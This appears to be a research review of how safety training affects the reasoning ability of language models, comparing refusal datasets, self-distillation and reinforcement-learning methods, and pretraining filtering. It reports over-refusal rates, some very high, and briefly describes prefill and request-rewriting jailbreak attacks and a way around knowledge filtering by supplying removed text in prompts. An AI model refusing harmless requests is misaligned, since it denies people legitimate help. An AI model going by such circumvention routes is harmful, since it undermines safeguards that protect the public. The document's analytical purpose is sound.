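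They also measured how closely each trained model's answers to mathematics problems resembled the original model's, both in wording and in meaning. Accuracy generally rose and fell with this similarity. But comparing mathematics answers after training doesn't measure the distribution gap, which concerns the safety examples. A model that stops working through its solutions will score badly and write less like it used to, whatever caused the change. A more informative test would measure how probable each safety example was under the original model, then check whether the least probable ones did the most harm.

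Rewriting helped in the second experiment, but the smaller gap may not be the only reason. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence in all 1,000 examples, so the model sees it 5,000 times in five passes. Rewriting probably replaces it with many different sentences. R1-ACT, which also relies on stock phrases, gained 21 points from rewriting, while STAR-1, whose reasoning was already varied, gained only 3. One would expect this difference if repetition caused much of the damage.

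Longer reasoning probably isn't the explanation. In the rewritten DirectRefusal example that Xie and colleagues print, the new thought, "For safety, I must not answer this question," is about as short as the old one.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) gives some further support to the gap explanation. It reports that STAR-1 had worked well on models descended from DeepSeek-R1 but that few researchers had tried it on others. The paper suggests that the data suit those models because R1 wrote the reasoning. This is only a hypothesis, and the paper also finds that SafeChain, which comes from a DeepSeek model too, leaves reasoning scores far below those of the original models.

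### How many examples does refusal need?

Very few safety examples seem to be enough to make a model much safer. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on ten examples from each dataset, and its average safety score rose from 38.3 to 89.3 with DirectRefusal, 98.2 with STAR-1 and 88.4 with R1-ACT. For STAR-1, the other 990 examples added only 0.2 points.

Work by In and colleagues suggests that so few examples may be enough because they make a model use a judgement it can already make. The team found that DeepSeek's 7B and 8B reasoning models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as ordinary chat models could, but often helped with the harmful ones anyway. A short instruction to judge the request first lowered R1-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 80% to 55%, without any training.

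If so, much of a large safety dataset may teach style more than safety, and developers might reduce the tax by using fewer examples. Xie and colleagues' ten-example comparison covers safety and refusals but not reasoning, so it doesn't show how much reasoning skill this would preserve. The models trained on ten examples also refused many harmless requests.

### Do the training settings exaggerate the loss?

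The losses in Xie and colleagues' main results are much larger than those in the papers that introduced STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Wang and colleagues trained R1-7B on STAR-1, and Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on it. Both teams trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and updated all the parameters. On the three tests that both teams used, R1-7B lost an average of 1 point and s1.1-7B lost 18.

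The number of epochs was the same, so it can't explain this difference. The learning rate might, because Xie and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times Wang and colleagues' rate. *Safety Tax* also used the higher rate. But the two 7B models also differ in origin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B more gently, with a lower learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and QLoRA, a memory-saving method that trains a few added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. With rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the model reached a safety score of 98.7 and a reasoning score of 59.2, slightly above its reasoning score before training. Under the harsher settings, the same examples had lowered the reasoning score by 9 points. This fits the finding in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) that such methods largely avoid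 the tax.

The matching run with original DirectRefusal examples scored 58.0 on reasoning, but its scores on all three safety tests were identical to those of the untrained model. This is puzzling because In and colleagues used nearly the same QLoRA settings, and their plain refusals made R1-7B very safe while lowering its reasoning score by 17 points. Either the training barely changed s1.1-7B or the results contain an error. The experiment by In and colleagues also shows that plain refusals can seriously damage reasoning at a low learning rate.

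The effect of the 5,000-token answer limit is harder to judge. If safety training made a model write more, the limit would cut off more of its answers and exaggerate the loss. The limit would mostly lower the original model's score, and make the loss look smaller, if training made the model write less, as DirectRefusal probably does. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the score of a Qwen chat model of the same size, and the limit may well have lowered that result.

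The scoring of answers also seems to have had problems. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so guessing should earn about 10%, yet the model scored 4.3% after training on R1-ACT. It must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could recognise. The model may have learned this from R1-ACT's harmful examples, which leave the answer empty. Some of the measured tax may therefore come from failing to state an answer, and the model's reasoning may have suffered less than the score suggests.

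### The same examples at different sizes

We can't tell from the s1.1-7B results alone whether model size also matters, but Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal too. The table gives each model's average loss on the three reasoning tests that both took.

| Points lost | 7B | 32B | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 46.6 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Rewritten examples | 9.2 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
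| Effect of rewriting | 37.4 | 17.5 | |

The small model lost far more than the large one with the original examples, but almost the same amount with the rewritten ones. This interaction is like the one in the invented example of recipes A and B. Safety levels were also fairly close, with average scores of 99.5 and 97.0 for the original examples and 96.3 and 93.9 for the rewritten ones.

The 20-point effect of size is uncertain, though. *Safety Tax* reported a MATH500 score of 48.8% for s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal, while Xie and colleagues got 74.4% with the same learning rate and number of epochs. Using the earlier paper's drop in MATH500 score would shrink the effect of size to about 12 points. Two sizes with one run each are also too few to establish a trend.

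Wang and colleagues tested STAR-1 on five of DeepSeek's distilled models:

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The smallest model gained about twice as much safety as the largest and lost only 1.2 points of reasoning. The 32B model had a small alignment bonus, but only because of one programming test, HumanEval. Without that test, its average fell slightly.

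Most of these changes are too small to interpret. The reasoning average includes AIME, which has only 30 questions, so one answer there moves the average by 0.7 points. AIME scores can also be unstable. When In and colleagues added their instruction about harmful requests to a 7B model trained on SafeChain, its score rose from 16.7% to 46.7%. When they trained models from 1.5B to 14B on R1-ACT, the changes in reasoning again showed no trend with size, ranging from a loss of 3.1 points at 7B to a gain of 1.7 at 8B.

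The five models also differ in the base model they were built from. The 1.5B and 7B models come from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, the 14B and 32B models from general versions, and the 8B model from Llama. Even so, the results suggest that a small model needn't lose much reasoning skill when it learns to refuse harmful requests. But these results don't count refusals of harmless requests, which were much more common in the 1.5B model.

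The choice of examples still mattered for that model. When Wang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 SafeChain examples, its reasoning score fell by 2.9 points and its safety score reached only 66.1. With all 40,000 examples, reasoning fell by 4.2 points and safety reached 71.3. STAR-1 made the model safer with a smaller loss of reasoning than SafeChain did, so the datasets can be compared here without first matching their safety levels.

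Small reasoning models may also depend more on the reasoning in their safety examples. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1 and kept only the answers, the safety score after training was 36 points lower for the 1.5B model, 14 lower for the 7B and 5 lower for the 8B. Ordinary chat models became slightly safer without the reasoning, so examples that suit one kind of model may not suit another of the same size.

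## Training on the model's own outputs

Xie and colleagues reduced the loss in s1.1-7B by having the model rewrite safety examples in its own words. Developers can go further by having the model write the examples from scratch, or by having it write new responses throughout training so that it always learns from text it would produce at that moment.

Training on saved text is off-policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is how a model chooses its outputs). This is true even if the model wrote the text, because the text stays fixed while the model changes during training. On-policy training uses text that the current model has just generated. RLHF is on-policy, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy.

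### Why fresh text may do less damage

A model can become equally safe in many ways, some of which change it more than others. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, refuses in its usual style 8% of the time, and refuses in an unfamiliar, formal style 2% of the time. In a simple kind of on-policy training, the model samples responses, a program discards the unsafe ones, and the model learns from the rest. It will learn to refuse in its usual style about 80% of the time and formally about 20%, the same four-to-one ratio as before. If a developer instead fine-tunes it on formal refusals, it will learn to use only the formal style.

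Both versions always refuse. But the KL divergence from the starting model is 2.3 after on-policy training and 3.9 after fine-tuning on formal refusals, because fine-tuning made the model always give a response that it originally gave only 2% of the time. If a larger divergence does more harm to other skills, on-policy training should have a lower alignment tax.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested that idea on tasks unrelated to safety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. They also trained a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, with a reward based only on task success and no KL penalty.

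The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tests, such as MMLU and HumanEval, almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to retrain many times. They first trained it to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone, to tell even from odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of labels were equally good. How much the network forgot about clothing closely followed the KL divergence between its old and new answers on the digits (R² of 0.96,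 where 1 is a perfect fit). The size of the change in its parameters predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

Supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning, or less, if its examples are close enough to what the model already does. When the researchers fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels that would change it least, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. On-policy training seems to help because it tends to find a solution close to the original model, so a developer who can find one another way may not need it.

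Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues ruled this out as the main reason it better preserves old skills, at least on the chemistry questions. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also used incorrect answers did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning.

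All the language experiments used a single 3B model, so they can't show whether the same divergence harms a small model more than a large one. In Bai and colleagues' RLHF runs, small models did seem to be harmed more. A method that reduces divergence could therefore lower the tax at every size and still leave small models at a disadvantage.

### ThinkSafe: refusals in the model's own words

A model that complies with most harmful requests produces few refusals to train on. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) solved this by adding an instruction to each harmful request, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless requests without the instruction. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, filters out unsafe responses. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the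 remaining responses, with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

Since the model writes everything before training starts, ThinkSafe is off-policy. Lee and colleagues show that the divergence of any set of safe responses r from the starting model p₀ has two parts:

$$D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p_0) = -\log\alpha + D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p_0^{+})$$

α is the probability that the starting model responds safely, and p₀⁺ is the starting model with its unsafe responses removed. In the example above, α is 0.1. The first part is then 2.3, which no method can avoid, and training on formal refusals adds 1.6. Examples from another model usually add something too. So can ThinkSafe's instruction, which may change the kind of refusal the model writes. Lee and colleagues therefore prove that ThinkSafe stays closer to the starting model only if the instruction distorts its responses less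 than an outside teacher would.

They note that model size doesn't appear in this comparison. But size may still matter through α. Before safety training, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses to about 63% of harmful prompts in their tests, compared with 47% for the 1.7B model and 30% for the 4B. Safety training has to change a model more if it rarely refuses, regardless of where the training examples come from.

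The table shows their results for the two smallest models. They used LoRA for every method.

| Training data | 0.6B: reasoning points lost | 0.6B: harmful responses | 1.7B: reasoning points lost | 1.7B: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.6% | – | 46.6% |
| SafeChain | 5.1 | 60.4% | 3.9 | 49.6% |
| DirectRefusal | 4.3 | 30.7% | 0.9 | 26.7% |
| STAR-1 | 3.3 | 48.4% | −0.2 | 30.6% |
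| ThinkSafe | 1.0 | 37.4% | 0.5 | 22.5% |

The 0.6B model lost about 3.4 points more than the 1.7B model with DirectRefusal or STAR-1, but only half a point more with ThinkSafe. DirectRefusal made the 0.6B model safer than ThinkSafe did, but the model it trained refused 84% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

### OPSA: a correction at every token

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that a model can lose skill even when it learns from its own saved text. Their method, OPSA, replaces the saved text with new responses:

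1. The model answers a request, with no safety instruction in the prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same request with an added instruction. For a harmful request, the instruction is to refuse. For a harmless one, it is to help.
3. At each token of the answer, the frozen copy calculates how probable it finds every possible next token, given what the model has written so far.
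4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, and the model answers the next batch of requests.

For a request x with instruction c, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where p₀ is the frozen copy and p_θ the model in training. The main experiments used an equal mixture of this divergence and the same divergence with the two models swapped. Apart from that, the loss resembles the one in Askell and colleagues' context distillation, which used fixed text.

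Suppose the model would begin its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, while the copy would do the reverse. The divergence at that token is about 1.8. Later, both might continue a sentence with "However" 60% of the time and "But" 40%. The divergence there is zero, so OPSA changes nothing. If a saved example contained "But", supervised fine-tuning would still push the model towards that word. These pushes cancel out over many fresh samples, but a model that sees the same few examples several times can learn their accidental wording.

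Fu and colleagues measured where the model and the copy diverge, using 500 of Qwen3-0.6B's responses to harmful requests. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was also high on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks, such as those for titles. More of this divergence remained after ThinkSafe than after OPSA.

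The instruction has to be strong enough to change the copy's behaviour. The researchers generated 30 versions of it and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction, and harmfulness fell each time the instruction got stronger. Their detailed results suggest that over-refusal rose as well, although they report no matching rise. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of requests after training with the weakest instruction and 23.5% after training with the strongest.

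### OPSA at five model sizes

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe and SafeChain on Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, training all parameters in each case. The reasoning column gives the average score on five tests, two of them in programming. The other columns give the average share of harmful responses on three tests and the average share of harmless requests refused on two.

| Model | Method | Reasoning | Points lost | Harmful responses | Over-refusal |
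|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Before training | 51.7 | – | 65.9% | 1.7% |
| | SafeChain | 39.1 | 12.7 | 46.7% | 2.5% |
| | ThinkSafe | 44.3 | 7.4 | 19.0% | 14.8% |
| | OPSA | 48.0 | 3.7 | 15.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | 71.4 | – | 49.2% | 0.2% |
| | SafeChain | 66.3 | 5.1 | 40.5% | 1.3% |
| | ThinkSafe | 67.8 | 3.6 | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| | OPSA | 72.0 | −0.6 | 3.9% | 11.9% |
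| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 84.0 | – | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| | SafeChain | 84.3 | −0.2 | 34.0% | 0.8% |
| | ThinkSafe | 83.3 | 0.7 | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| | OPSA | 86.6 | −2.5 | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Before training | 61.2 | – | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| | SafeChain | 59.8 | 1.4 | 51.1% | 2.6% |
| | ThinkSafe | 57.6 | 3.6 | 42.0% | 13.9% |
| | OPSA | 60.9 | 0.3 | 32.3% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Before training | 73.0 | – | 54.8% | 0.3% |
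| | SafeChain | 69.5 | 3.5 | 34.4% | 1.1% |
| | ThinkSafe | 71.1 | 1.9 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| | OPSA | 71.8 | 1.2 | 8.8% | 4.1% |

(The paper prints 0.15% for the over-refusal of R1-Distill-8B before training, but its two component rates average 0.3%.)

OPSA preserved more reasoning than ThinkSafe in all five models and left fewer harmful responses in four of them, so its lower tax doesn't come from a smaller gain in safety on these tests. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that adapt to the model. OPSA better resisted attacks in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer for the model, but three of the five models were easier to break after OPSA than after ThinkSafe when another model kept rewriting the request.

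ThinkSafe's loss on Qwen3-0.6B was 7.4 points here but only 1.0 in Lee and colleagues' own experiments. They used LoRA, so some of the loss that OPSA avoids may come from training every parameter. However, the tests weren't identical, and their model remained about twice as likely to give a harmful response.

### Does the small models' extra loss shrink?

Subtracting the larger model's loss from the smaller one's gives the extra cost of being small:

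| Comparison | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B and 8B | 12.9 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B and 8B | −2.1 | 1.7 | −1.0 |

Training Qwen3-0.6B on its own text instead of SafeChain's, which a 70B model wrote, halved its extra loss. Switching from ThinkSafe to OPSA barely changed the extra loss, because OPSA raised reasoning scores by similar amounts at all three sizes (3.7 points at 0.6B, 4.2 at 1.7B and 3.3 at 8B).

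However, this result depends on the programming tests. OPSA raised Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score from 82.9 to 93.3, and SafeChain raised it almost as much. Safety training probably didn't teach the model that much programming. Fu and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, so the trained models may have finished more of them within the limit. On the three mathematics and science tests alone, Qwen3-0.6B's extra loss was 9.3 points with SafeChain, 7.7 with ThinkSafe and 4.7 with OPSA, so on-policy training did narrow the gap between sizes on these tests.

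Among the R1 models, the small one shows no clear disadvantage under any method. Fu and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so gaps of a point or two in either family could be due to chance.

ThinkSafe and OPSA differ in more than the age of their training text. OPSA trains on the copy's full set of probabilities at each position instead of one recorded word, and it instructs the copy to be helpful with harmless requests. A cleaner experiment would train with OPSA's loss on saved responses and, separately, on new ones.

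### What the gains of 8.85 and 5.49 points measure

In their abstract, Fu and colleagues report that the smaller models had the largest gains over ThinkSafe in a composite safety score, with 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. The score is 100 minus the average of the three harmfulness rates and the two over-refusal rates. The corresponding gains in reasoning were 3.33 and 3.66 points.

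The score includes over-refusal, so a model can improve on it without becoming less harmful. Refusing fewer harmless requests accounted for about 61% of the gain on Qwen3-0.6B and about a third of the gain on R1-Distill-1.5B.

Larger gains in small models could mean that the training method was the problem, but they also fit the view that size matters, because the small models had more room to improve. After ThinkSafe, Qwen3-0.6B was 17.3 points short of a perfect composite score and Qwen3-8B was only 3.9 points short. OPSA closed 32% of the shortfall in Qwen3-0.6B, between 25% and 30% in the 1.7B model and the two R1 models, and only 8% in Qwen3-8B. Apart from Qwen3-8B, the models closed a similar share of their shortfalls, so those with larger shortfalls gained more points.

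Smaller Qwen3 models gave more harmful responses before training and lost more reasoning performance under each method. Size therefore set the potential loss, and the training method determined how much of it occurred, from 3.7 to 12.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is the older form of on-policy training, and two teams have compared it directly with supervised fine-tuning as a way to make reasoning models safer. *Beyond SFT* used the harmful requests from STAR-1 for both methods. For reinforcement learning, an 8B reward model scored the responses and a KL penalty limited drift.

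| Model | Method | AIR-Bench safety | GPQA | Average of four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | Before training | 0.26 | 49.2 | 54.5 |
| | Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 0.40 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| | Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 68.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 58.3 | 68.5 |

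Reinforcement learning produced the safest models and the best average reasoning, but fine-tuning on STAR-1 didn't lower average reasoning either. On Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning lowered the GPQA score by 1.2 points, while fine-tuning on STAR-1 didn't lower it. The choice of training examples made a bigger difference than the training method. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on another safety dataset, R2D-R1, lowered its average by 7.8 points and left it less safe than STAR-1 did. The two models tested are too close in size to show a trend, and neither is small by the standards of this debate.

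In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of model sizes. They compared STAR-1 with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which rewarded responses only for being safe. They also tested their own method, SAVeR², in which a grader scores whether the reasoning checks the request for harm, whether the response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether a refusal offers useful advice. The table gives the average points lost across five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

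| Method | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| PPO | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| SAVeR² | −1.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning still had an alignment tax at every size, but the tax was highest in the 7B model, so it didn't fall steadily as the models grew. GRPO gives the fairest comparison between sizes because it brought the three models to similar average safety scores (79, 79 and 82). The loss from STAR-1 rose with size, though the 14B model lost only 1.4 points in Wang and colleagues' own tests.

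SAVeR² did best, but not only because it is on-policy. It also trains the model on mathematics and programming problems, which could raise the scores by itself. At each update, it removes any part of the safety update that works against reasoning. Without this step, the 7B model's MATH500 score was 2.5 points lower and its LiveCodeBench score 1.2 points lower. The accompanying proof guarantees no loss only for very small updates, and gives a limit on the loss for larger ones. Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points, so even a very large model can still have a small alignment tax.

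### When on-policy training did not help

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found less benefit from OPSA than Fu and colleagues did. Each cell below gives the reasoning points lost and, in brackets, the share of responses to harmful requests that were safe.

| Method | Text | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | Saved | 5.5 (88%) | 2.0 (93%) | 0.4 (92%) |
| ThinkSafe | Saved | 2.5 (79%) | 0.6 (93%) | 1.9 (70%) |
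| GRPO | New | 2.8 (84%) | 2.8 (95%) | 0.9 (85%) |
| OPSA | New | 2.9 (89%) | 1.1 (97%) | 1.0 (93%) |
| EOPSA | New | 1.1 (91%) | 0.4 (98%) | 0.0 (96%) |

On Qwen3-4B, GRPO reduced reasoning scores more than either method that used saved text, and the three models were about equally safe after training. OPSA reduced reasoning scores slightly more than ThinkSafe on both Qwen3 models, but it also made them safer. For Qwen3-1.7B, this conflicts with Fu and colleagues' results, in which OPSA scored 4.2 points above ThinkSafe on reasoning. The two teams used different reasoning tests and training settings. Many of the gaps are also within the noise, since scores on GPQA alone typically varied by two or three points between repeated runs.

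Liu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in training like OPSA's. First, once the model has written a long stretch of harmful text, the frozen copy tends to continue it despite its instruction, so its corrections late in the answer are unreliable. Second, many of the corrections have nothing to do with safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but most of those tokens were function words, changes of wording, or places where the model and the copy already ranked the same word highest.

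Their method, EOPSA, addresses both problems. It starts with answers of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones only when the copy can rescue at least 75% of answers at that length. It also trains only on tokens where the copy shifts from compliance towards caution, for instance by replacing "make" with "check". On Qwen3-1.7B, EOPSA trained on about 7 tokens per answer, compared with about 800 for OPSA.

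Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on one kind of token at a time. Training only on words that signal a safety check raised the share of safe responses from 54% to 89% and lowered the average score on two reasoning tests by only 0.2 points. Training only on function words raised the share to 76% and lowered the average by 1.3 points. Almost any training towards the cautious copy seems to make this model safer, but training on words unrelated to safety lowers its reasoning scores more.

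## What pretraining contributes

Safety training has less to change in a model that already behaves well. In Lee and colleagues' formula, safety training causes a divergence from the starting model of at least −log α, where α is the probability that the starting model responds safely. If better pretraining raised α from 0.56 to 0.89, this minimum would fall from 0.58 to 0.12. Developers can try to raise α by removing, labelling or rewriting harmful text in the pretraining data, or by adding documents that describe good behaviour.

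Any of these could also reduce capability. The usual subtraction can't measure the loss because there is no earlier version of the model to compare with. Researchers have to pretrain a second model without the intervention, and *Alignment Pretraining* puts the price at about $35,000 for each model of 6.9 billion parameters. They therefore tend to train only one or two models per recipe, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

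### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9B models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. In the stricter version, a program removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a final stage of higher-quality text. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed there to about 5%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to keep the total number of tokens equal.

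The filtering deliberately removed knowledge in six areas, including dual-use virology, the genetic engineering of viruses, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on these subjects when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, the filtered ones resisted relearning this knowledge more than ten times longer than models with post-training safeguards.

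The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading or academic subjects outside biology. However, they left virology and medical genetics out of their MMLU scores because those subjects overlap with the knowledge they meant to remove. That is a sensible way to look for side effects, but a doctor or vaccine researcher might well notice a loss in those two subjects, and a tax calculated on all of MMLU would include it.

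This kind of loss is present as soon as pretraining ends, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't undo it. Users can get around some of it, since the filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users' models access to a database of the removed knowledge. The same ability is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, because any user could put the removed knowledge in the prompt.

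They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Both had similarly small effects on general ability, so neither had much of an alignment tax at this model size on the tests they used. But the researchers didn't turn their models into chat assistants, so the experiment can't show whether filtering reduces the alignment tax of ordinary safety training.

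### Removing toxic text can backfire

Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained a 1.7B model only on text that scored 0. They then trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on GSM8K to test whether harmless training would make it less safe. After this fine-tuning, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text. Average scores on nine capability tests were almost the same, at 42.7% for the filtered model and 42.8% for the unfiltered one.

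O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model that was never trained on them can't easily work it out. Insulting someone or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can do it without being trained on much harmful text. It may even need examples of harm to recognise what to avoid. The researchers call this speculation, though an experiment on toxic text provides some support.

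### Toxic text that made detoxification cheaper

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture, and the researchers trained two models at each percentage.

Li and colleagues' reasoning resembles Young's theory, in which safety training does more damage when the safety direction overlaps with other skills. They first trained a toy transformer with only four dimensions to represent 12 features. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped heavily with others. As the researchers added data about those features, keeping the width fixed, the overlap fell towards the average. Overlap therefore depends on the training data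 as well as on width, but Young's assumption of random packing leaves out the effect of the data.

If adding toxic text to the pretraining data gives toxicity a clearer direction of its own inside the model, developers should be able to suppress it with less harm to other skills. Li and colleagues tested this with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. They measured the harm to other skills as the rise in loss on ordinary web text. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts and Toxigen.

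| Pretraining data | Steering | Real Toxicity Prompts | Toxigen | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 31.2 | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| | Weak | 24.8 | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| | Medium | 20.4 | 28.3 | 2.72 |
| | Strong | 13.3 | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 46.1 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| | Weak | 20.1 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| | Medium | 14.3 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| | Strong | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data. But steering its toxicity score down to about 20 on Real Toxicity Prompts raised its loss by only 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the clean-data model. A rise of 0.12 means the model assigns the correct next token about 11% less probability on average, and a rise of 0.03 means about 3% less.

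The advantage of including toxic text in pretraining shrinks when the target is stricter. At a score of 13 or 14 on the same prompts, the alignment tax was 0.28 for the clean model and 0.23 for the model trained with toxic text. The advantage was much larger on Toxigen, where weak steering brought the model trained with toxic text down to 16.3 at a tax of 0.03, while the clean model needed strong steering, at a tax of 0.28, to get down to 19.8. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the mixture, the steered models became more toxic again.

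Steering changes no parameters, so the results for DPO are closer to an ordinary alignment tax. DPO raised the loss by 0.11 in both models, while toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts fell from 31.2 to 29.7 in the clean model and from 46.1 to 13.0 in the model pretrained with 10% toxic text. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models' scores were much closer, at 28.0 and 25.8. The effect of the training method evidently depends on the pretraining data, at least for a model of about a billion parameters.

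This is the most direct evidence that pretraining can change the later alignment tax while model size stays fixed. However, toxic language is a narrow part of safety, and loss on web text is a crude measure of skill, since learning to write like an assistant may be enough to raise it.

### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful text and mark it as harmful. The model then learns from the text but can be steered away from imitating it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment of this kind, used preference scores to label the pretraining data. Models of about 100 million parameters trained this way were less toxic than models fine-tuned after pretraining.

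The labels worked best when training included them from the start. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares models on prompts designed to provoke bad responses. Using preference feedback throughout pretraining always beat using it only for the last 330 million tokens, and usually beat using it only for the last 1.6 billion.

Labels could make the base model worse at predicting ordinary text, which doesn't contain them. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, two earlier methods that label text with its toxicity had losses of 2.71 and 2.73, against 2.60 for the clean model without labels. DPO raised the loss by about as much in the same experiment.

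Maini and colleagues combined labels with rewriting. They had a language model rewrite mildly or moderately harmful text so that it explained the harm. In one example, a web page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful text into conversations in which one speaker refuses a request, and then into articles with a moral lesson. In some runs they also inserted a special warning tag at 5% of positions in unsafe text.

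The table shows the results as each kind of data was added. The middle column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the final fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average of nine capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals too | 25.1% | – |
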